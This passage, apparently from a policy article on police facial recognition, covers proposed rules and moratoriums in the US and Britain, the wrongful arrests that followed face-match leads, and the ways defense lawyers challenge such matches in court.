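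Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, had the most detailed alternative. He would ban face surveillance for ordinary policing and allow searches for a particular suspect only on what he called "probable cause plus": a sworn statement of probable cause, care to avoid collecting other people's faces, and a record of what police did. This is stricter than the 2016 bill because it would cover mug shots too. Ferguson mainly argued that courts decide cases one at a time and years late, so people who wait for the Fourth Amendment to protect them will wait too long. If Congress wouldn't regulate, he favored a pause.

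Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted police to stop using facial recognition until scientific evidence showed that it was mature. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because it can hide failures on particular groups. One government test set she examined was 75% male and 80% lighter-skinned. Her condition is harder to apply now, because the technology may be mature for comparing good mug shots but not for searching with surveillance images. Better accuracy would not have fully satisfied her, because police could still use an unbiased system to target people by race.

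Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU also asked for a pause, but expected some uses to stay illegal after it ended, including real-time tracking and use at protests. Before allowing any others, she wanted lawmakers to ask whether a less invasive method would do the same job. Her objection applied even to accurate face recognition, because the technology is cheap and secret, works at enormous scale, and identifies people by their faces, which they cannot leave behind when they go out.

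Cedric Alexander, a police veteran of 40 years and former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, doubted that a total moratorium was the answer. He argued that face recognition can help keep communities safe and that much of the trouble starts when companies sell it to departments without proper training. He wanted training, standards and public disclosure. But he also said that departments should not be using the software if they can't explain how they used it, and that software that fails to meet a proper standard has no place in society.

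The five therefore disagreed less than the labels suggest. All of them wanted rules, and they differed mainly over what police should do until the rules were written. Some crimes will go unsolved during a pause, a concern Alexander took more seriously than the others did. ITIF, the think tank that disputed the findings of racial bias, also sent the committee a letter. It has long opposed bans, arguing that they remove legitimate uses along with abusive ones when lawmakers could prohibit the abuses directly. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a moratorium where lawmakers haven't yet prohibited any abuses.

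### What legislatures did

In 2020 Garvie and her colleague Jameson Spivack compared the options in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*. By that July, ten cities and towns, all in California or Massachusetts, had banned government use of face recognition. Bans are simple and strong, but they can cover uses nobody meant to prohibit. San Francisco had to amend its ban because it stopped city employees from unlocking their work phones with their faces.

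Some moratoriums expire on a set date, and if the legislature does nothing before then, police can start using face recognition again with no safeguards. Springfield, Massachusetts, for example, paused its use until 2025. Other moratoriums last until lawmakers authorize the technology, sometimes with minimum conditions that the new law must meet. Regulation instead lets police keep using face recognition under rules. Spivack and Garvie thought narrow rules were the easiest to pass, because police and companies support them, but warned that they often fail to prevent the main harms and may use up the political will for anything stronger. One narrow rule, California's ban on face recognition with police body cameras, was due to end in January 2023.

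Virginia tried the kind of moratorium that lasts until lawmakers act. A 2021 law barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's express approval, and in 2022 the legislature gave that approval, with an accuracy standard and a list of permitted uses. Police got the technology back only with conditions attached, which is how such a moratorium is supposed to work, though opponents of the technology could fairly call the result a defeat.

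Other states set rules from the start. Washington's 2020 law requires testing in working conditions, training, disclosure to defendants, and a warrant for ongoing or real-time use. A warrant is a lower bar than the life-threatening emergency in the 2016 bill. The governor vetoed the section creating a task force because the budget didn't fund it. Maine's 2021 law prohibits most government use, except for serious crimes where police have probable cause. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, limits searches to listed crimes and bars live identification. In *The Face of Criminality*, a law review article proposing warrants for face recognition, Jones (2026) groups state limits under headings that include probable cause and serious or violent crime, both of which were central to the 2016 bill.

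Congress has done much less. A 2020 bill would have halted federal use of facial recognition until Congress authorized it, and would have withheld some grants from state and local agencies that did not adopt similar moratoriums. It failed, and so did the versions its supporters introduced in 2021 and 2023.

New Orleans shows how police can get around a local rule. The city banned face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned passersby for wanted people. The police had paused the alerts a month earlier. The 2016 bill might not have prevented this. It forbids officers to "use or request" continuous face recognition, and an officer who received an alert from a private group could claim to have done neither.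 A law written today would also need to cover receiving the results of face recognition run by others.

The bill has a larger gap in immigration enforcement. It defines a targeted search as one made "as part of a specific criminal investigation", but being in the country unlawfully is often a civil matter. An immigration agent who scans one person on the street to check their status is arguably making neither a targeted search nor a continuous one, so the bill's limits might not apply. The drafters had criminal investigations in mind in 2016. Now that immigration agents and some local police carry face-scanning apps, the bill needs a definition that covers any attempt by an officer to identify someone by face.

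### Live scanning in Britain

In Britain, by contrast, police routinely scan crowds from vans, although Garvie and her colleagues considered live scanning the most dangerous use of facial recognition. Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that the practice grew without a specific law. In February 2024 the software mistook Shaun Thompson for someone else outside London Bridge station, and officers told him he was a "wanted man." He was on his way home from volunteering with an anti-knife-crime group. In 2026 London's Metropolitan Police used live scanning in a protest operation for the first time, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

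On November 4, 2026 the British government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a binding code of practice, independent testing for bias, and a law that allows police to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The 2016 bill would require a judge's approval before each deployment, whereas the British plan relies mostly on supervision by a regulator.

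Requiring police to expect wanted people nearby before scanning a crowd should also reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people and wrongly flags one in 10,000, producing five false alerts. If the crowd includes one wanted person and the system catches them, five of the six alerts are wrong. With 20 wanted people, all caught, five of 25 are wrong. Buolamwini and Guliani both cited error rates above 90% from early British trials. Those rates were the share of alerts that were wrong, and even fairly accurate software can produce a rate that high when hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted.

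The government's evidence of benefit comes largely from Croydon, in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of people wanted for rape or kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before. The arrests are a real benefit, and anyone proposing a permanent ban would have to justify giving them up. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because it was announced without figures for similar areas without cameras, where crime may have fallen too. Garbett had already objected in February 2026, in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, that the police lacked the figures to show that live scanning made Londoners safer than other methods would, and called on them to stop using it immediately.

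The same announcement praises an operation that does not fit well with the promised law. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were on a register, but that does not mean they were wanted. The 2016 bill would have barred police from putting any of the 86 on a watchlist without probable cause to connect that person to a life-threatening crime. The British law will have to specify whether "wanted" includes people whom police only intend to monitor.

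## How a match becomes an arrest and how defense lawyers can challenge it

Most American police agencies treat a face recognition match as an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. The Michigan State Police print the rule at the top of the report that goes to the detective: "It is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." The NYPD's patrol guide has an equivalent rule. In her 2023 article for NACDL, Garvie argued that police often do not follow the rule in practice, because in many cases the match was the main or only evidence of identity.

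### How the rule fails

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a face recognition search. The detective's only other step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mug shot. The detective had not witnessed the crime, so this comparison just repeated what the software and its operator had already done. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, reports that police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Parks was innocent, but he considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence.

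Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after a facial recognition search and a photo array. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan et al., 2025) reconstructs the search from the records of his lawsuit. A state police analyst ran a poor-quality still against about 49 million images, using two algorithms that each returned 243 candidates. One list had an expired license photo of Williams in ninth place but did not include his current license photo, which was also in the database. The other list included neither photo. The analyst chose him anyway. Detectives then showed a photo array to a woman who had watched the store's video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. She could only judge which photo looked most like the man in the video, and the software had returned his photo because of that same resemblance.

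In a New York sock theft case, the witness had seen the thief, but detectives texted the witness a single photo and asked "Is this the guy" who had come into the store many times before. The witness had no other photos to choose from and could tell which answer the police expected.

### The known wrongful arrests

In May 2023 Garvie counted five people whom police had wrongly arrested and jailed after a face recognition error, all of them Black men. By April 2026 Yu and Wessler had counted 14 wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people. Eight of the 14 had already happened when Garvie published her figure, so at least three were missing from the public record then. The count depends on who finds out about the search and tells a lawyer or a reporter, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

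Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the list, learned only after her arrest how police came to suspect her. Someone had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at bank branches in three Maryland counties. By her lawyers' account, a bank investigator emailed a still of the suspect to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators. A member ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photo. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

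The detectives compared the photos themselves, thought the two women looked similar, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021.

More recent arrests have followed the same pattern. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In July 2025 US Marshals acting on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

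### Is the tool at fault or the police?

Defenders of face recognition attribute these cases to bad detective work. Merino and colleagues write that people who blame the technology "fundamentally misunderstand" how police are meant to use it, which is to support an ordinary investigation. Officers in the known cases often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents the heads of large police forces, says in its guidelines that a person must examine the candidates in detail, and calls this step "arguably the most important."

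The defenders are right about many of the arrests. A phone call or a height check would have cleared Trevis Williams, and Detroit police could see that Porcha Woodruff, whom they arrested for carjacking in 2023, was eight months pregnant. But a match can make officers less willing to believe evidence of innocence. Robert Dillon told Florida police that he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child at a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police used the match to discredit his alibi.

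Merino and colleagues' experiment also weakens their defense. They asked 100 people to judge whether pairs of photos, one sharp and one low-resolution, showed the same man. When the blurred face had ten pixels between the pupils, people were right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was 77%. At five pixels they were right 35.9% of the time and still 70.7% confident. The researchers chose difficult pairs and tested ordinary ability, so trained examiners might do better. Still, a detective who compares a blurred still with a mug shot, as in the Parks case, may become more confident in the match without gaining any evidence for it.

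Photo arrays are also less reliable when police found the suspect through face recognition. If police suspect someone for reasons other than appearance, such as a fingerprint, an innocent suspect is no more likely to resemble the culprit than the other people shown. Face recognition, however, selects people who resemble the culprit. If the other people in the array look less like the culprit, a careful witness may well choose the innocent lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups that face recognition had tainted in this way.

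### How much corroboration is enough?

Garvie responds to the defenders that "lead only" is an incomplete rule. Police follow leads of every quality, from good fingerprints to anonymous tips, and some departments have consulted psychics. How much more evidence they need depends on how good the lead was, and nobody has measured how good the leads from police face searches are.

Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect from an array 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 30% of the time. A pick doubles the odds that the suspect is guilty. If a department's face searches find the right person half the time, the pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 67%. If they find the right person one time in ten, it raises the probability from 10% to only 18%. A detective in either department has the same evidence, a face match and a witness's pick, and can't tell which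 probability applies.

Police follow up anonymous tips without knowing their error rate, and Garvie's argument doesn't rule out doing the same with a match. But it does show that they need evidence that has nothing to do with the suspect's face. If police were 50 times as likely to find the stolen goods with a guilty suspect as with an innocent one, finding them would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 85% even for the weaker lead. In 2019 Garvie recommended that police always use a photo array, never tell the witness about the face search, and also find a concrete link between the suspect and the crime, such as a shared address.

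Detroit accepted part of this when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. This rule would have prevented Woodruff's arrest, which was based on that combination. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

In 2018, an FBI section chief predicted that face matches would count as positive identification within two to three years, which would have ended the "lead only" limit. That period has long passed, and Clearview still tells police to treat its results as leads and verify them independently. Some officers nevertheless write as if a match were a positive identification. After a 2021 search in Jersey City returned several possible matches, an officer's report described "a positive match" for one man.

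### Finding out about the search

A defense lawyer can't challenge a face recognition search without knowing it happened. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face recognition, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). In Pinellas County, Florida, prosecutors gave the public defender's office no face recognition evidence in the system's first 15 years.

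In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, Rouse describes how an officer runs a facial recognition search, puts the chosen candidate in a lineup, and reports only that a witness identified the suspect, omitting the search. Court papers may also include the name of the vendor or database without any explanation of what it does.

Garvie suggests that lawyers request face recognition records whenever identity is in dispute and a photo or video of the suspect exists. The prosecution must then either deny that police ran a search or hand over the records. The request takes little effort and could expose searches that no document mentions. It can still fail if the prosecutor doesn't know about the search, which could easily happen when a stranger on a mailing list ran it.

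Garvie has spent years preparing lawyers for this work, including by teaching NACDL trainings in 2018 and 2020. Georgetown Law published her 2022 report with an affidavit she had written for a 2019 case, a motion to suppress an identification, and a "wish list" of records to request. After she joined NACDL, defense lawyers could also consult her about their cases.

### Asking for the records

The lawyer should ask for the original probe photo, every edited version, the full candidate list with scores, the operator's notes, and any record of the operator's training. The edited versions could show that police searched with a face that was partly invented. The list could show that the software ranked someone else above the defendant.

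In 2019, Garvie gave Congress the example of police charging a person whom the software scored at 70%, although it scored somebody else at 90%. The defense would want to know why the operator passed over the higher score, and where the other person was during the crime. A higher score doesn't prove that the other person did it, and the operator may have had a good reason for the choice, such as a visible scar. But the jury can't weigh that reason if nobody discloses the list of possible matches.

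The records can help either side. In the Jersey City case, one search ranked the defendant, Tybear Miles, eighth out of ten. Another returned five different photos of him as the top five results. A lawyer who saw only the first list would think the match was weaker than one who saw only the second.

The search records often no longer exist, because few agencies require officers to keep them. Prosecutors who can't comply with a disclosure order may drop the case or offer a better plea deal, so missing records sometimes help the defendant. But without the records, it is impossible to find out whether the search was sound.

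### Arguing that the defense is entitled to them

Garvie argues that these records are Brady material, the favorable evidence that prosecutors must disclose under *Brady v. Maryland*. Other candidates may point to a different culprit, and a blurred photo or an untrained operator may undermine the identification. She also compares the software to an eyewitness, citing a handbook that equates a 75% score with a witness who is 75% sure. This comparison may persuade a judge to order disclosure, but it wrongly treats the score as a probability.

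A Florida appeals court rejected the Brady argument in *Lynch v. State* (2018). Officers had bought drugs undercover and identified Willie Lynch through a face search that listed him as the most likely match. He wanted to see the other candidates' photos, but the court refused because he couldn't show that they resembled him. Garvie pointed out that he could hardly show this without seeing them. Part of the problem is the Brady standard, which requires a convicted defendant to show that the missing evidence could have changed the result.

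New Jersey's rules require broader disclosure, and defendants have done better there. In 2023 Judge Mawla's opinion in *State v. Arteaga* reversed a judge's denial of a robbery defendant's request for face recognition records. The court granted all 13 items he wanted, including the software's source code and error rate. Garvie was among the lawyers on a brief supporting the defendant.

In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court narrowed that ruling in the Miles case. An informant who had not seen the fatal shooting watched video recorded two blocks away and identified a man in it as "Fat Daddy." Police ran that man's Instagram photo through facial recognition software and got Miles's name. His sister and a former girlfriend then recognized him in other footage, so the match was probably correct. But no witness identified him as the shooter and no video showed the shooting, so even a correct match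 would not establish that he was guilty.

Prosecutors called face recognition an "investigatory tool" that they wouldn't mention at trial. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a unanimous court held, in an opinion by Justice Fasciale, that prosecutors must still disclose which tools police used and how. The records could help Miles question the identifications, criticize the investigation, or suggest another culprit. Fasciale refused to turn the 13 items into a checklist, and the court put off deciding on the source code until Miles could show a need for it. That seems sensible, because the photo and the candidate list will usually reveal more about a bad search than millions of learned variables would.

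A defendant who wins the right to records may still not receive them. The New Jersey State Police reported that they had no record of any request in the Miles case, and it remains unclear who ran the searches.

### Seeking a reliability hearing

Before trial, the defense can question the operator and call experts at a reliability hearing. Garvie thinks face recognition would fail the usual tests for scientific evidence, which depend on whether experts generally accept a method or whether it has a known error rate. Courts have mostly agreed that a match isn't ready to be used as proof at trial.

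Prosecutors avoid the question of reliability by not offering the match as proof. In *Geiger v. State* (2017), a Maryland appeals court wrote that "Reliability does not matter" because the match only guides the investigator. That reasoning would make sense if police always found independent evidence afterward, but it protects the weakest cases, in which the lineup depends on the match and the jury hears only about the lineup. By 2025, Rouse could find only three appellate decisions that examined face recognition, and none evaluated its reliability.

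In *United States v. Turner* (2022), by contrast, a federal trial judge in New Jersey granted a hearing on the whole identification procedure after the defense raised photo editing, cognitive bias and human error. Such a hearing can reveal how police made an identification, but the judge may still admit the evidence.

### Moving to suppress

If police steered a witness toward the suspect, the defense can ask the judge to exclude the identification. In *People v. Gomez* (2022), New York police sent a video of the crime to an officer who had previously arrested the man the software suggested. The court accepted that police had used face recognition only as a lead, not as the basis for the arrest, but still ordered a hearing on whether police had influenced the officer's identification. The defense can make the same argument when police text a witness a single photo.

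Evidence that police find with a warrant is harder to suppress. In a Cleveland murder case, a detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence. The identification came from a Clearview search that had returned photos of several people. Police searched Tolbert's home and reported finding a gun, but the trial judge excluded the evidence, according to Gizmodo's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Backfires in Murder Case*.

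To win on this ground, a defendant must show that the officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, and that an honest application would not have established probable cause. In September 2025, the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge in *State v. Tolbert* and sent the case back. According to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, the appeals court did not find that the detective had lied intentionally, and thought the other evidence might be enough for a warrant. The prosecution then appealed again, and in April 2026 the ACLU, NACDL and the Innocence Project urged the court to exclude the evidence.

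### Suing the police

Wrongly arrested people can also sue, and in November 2026 one such suit produced the clearest judicial statement yet of the "lead only" rule. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Osorio says the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied on a face match alone, against department policy.

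ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," and found "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. For now, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has yet to present his evidence. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an officer who obtained even a tainted lineup could argue that it corroborated the match.
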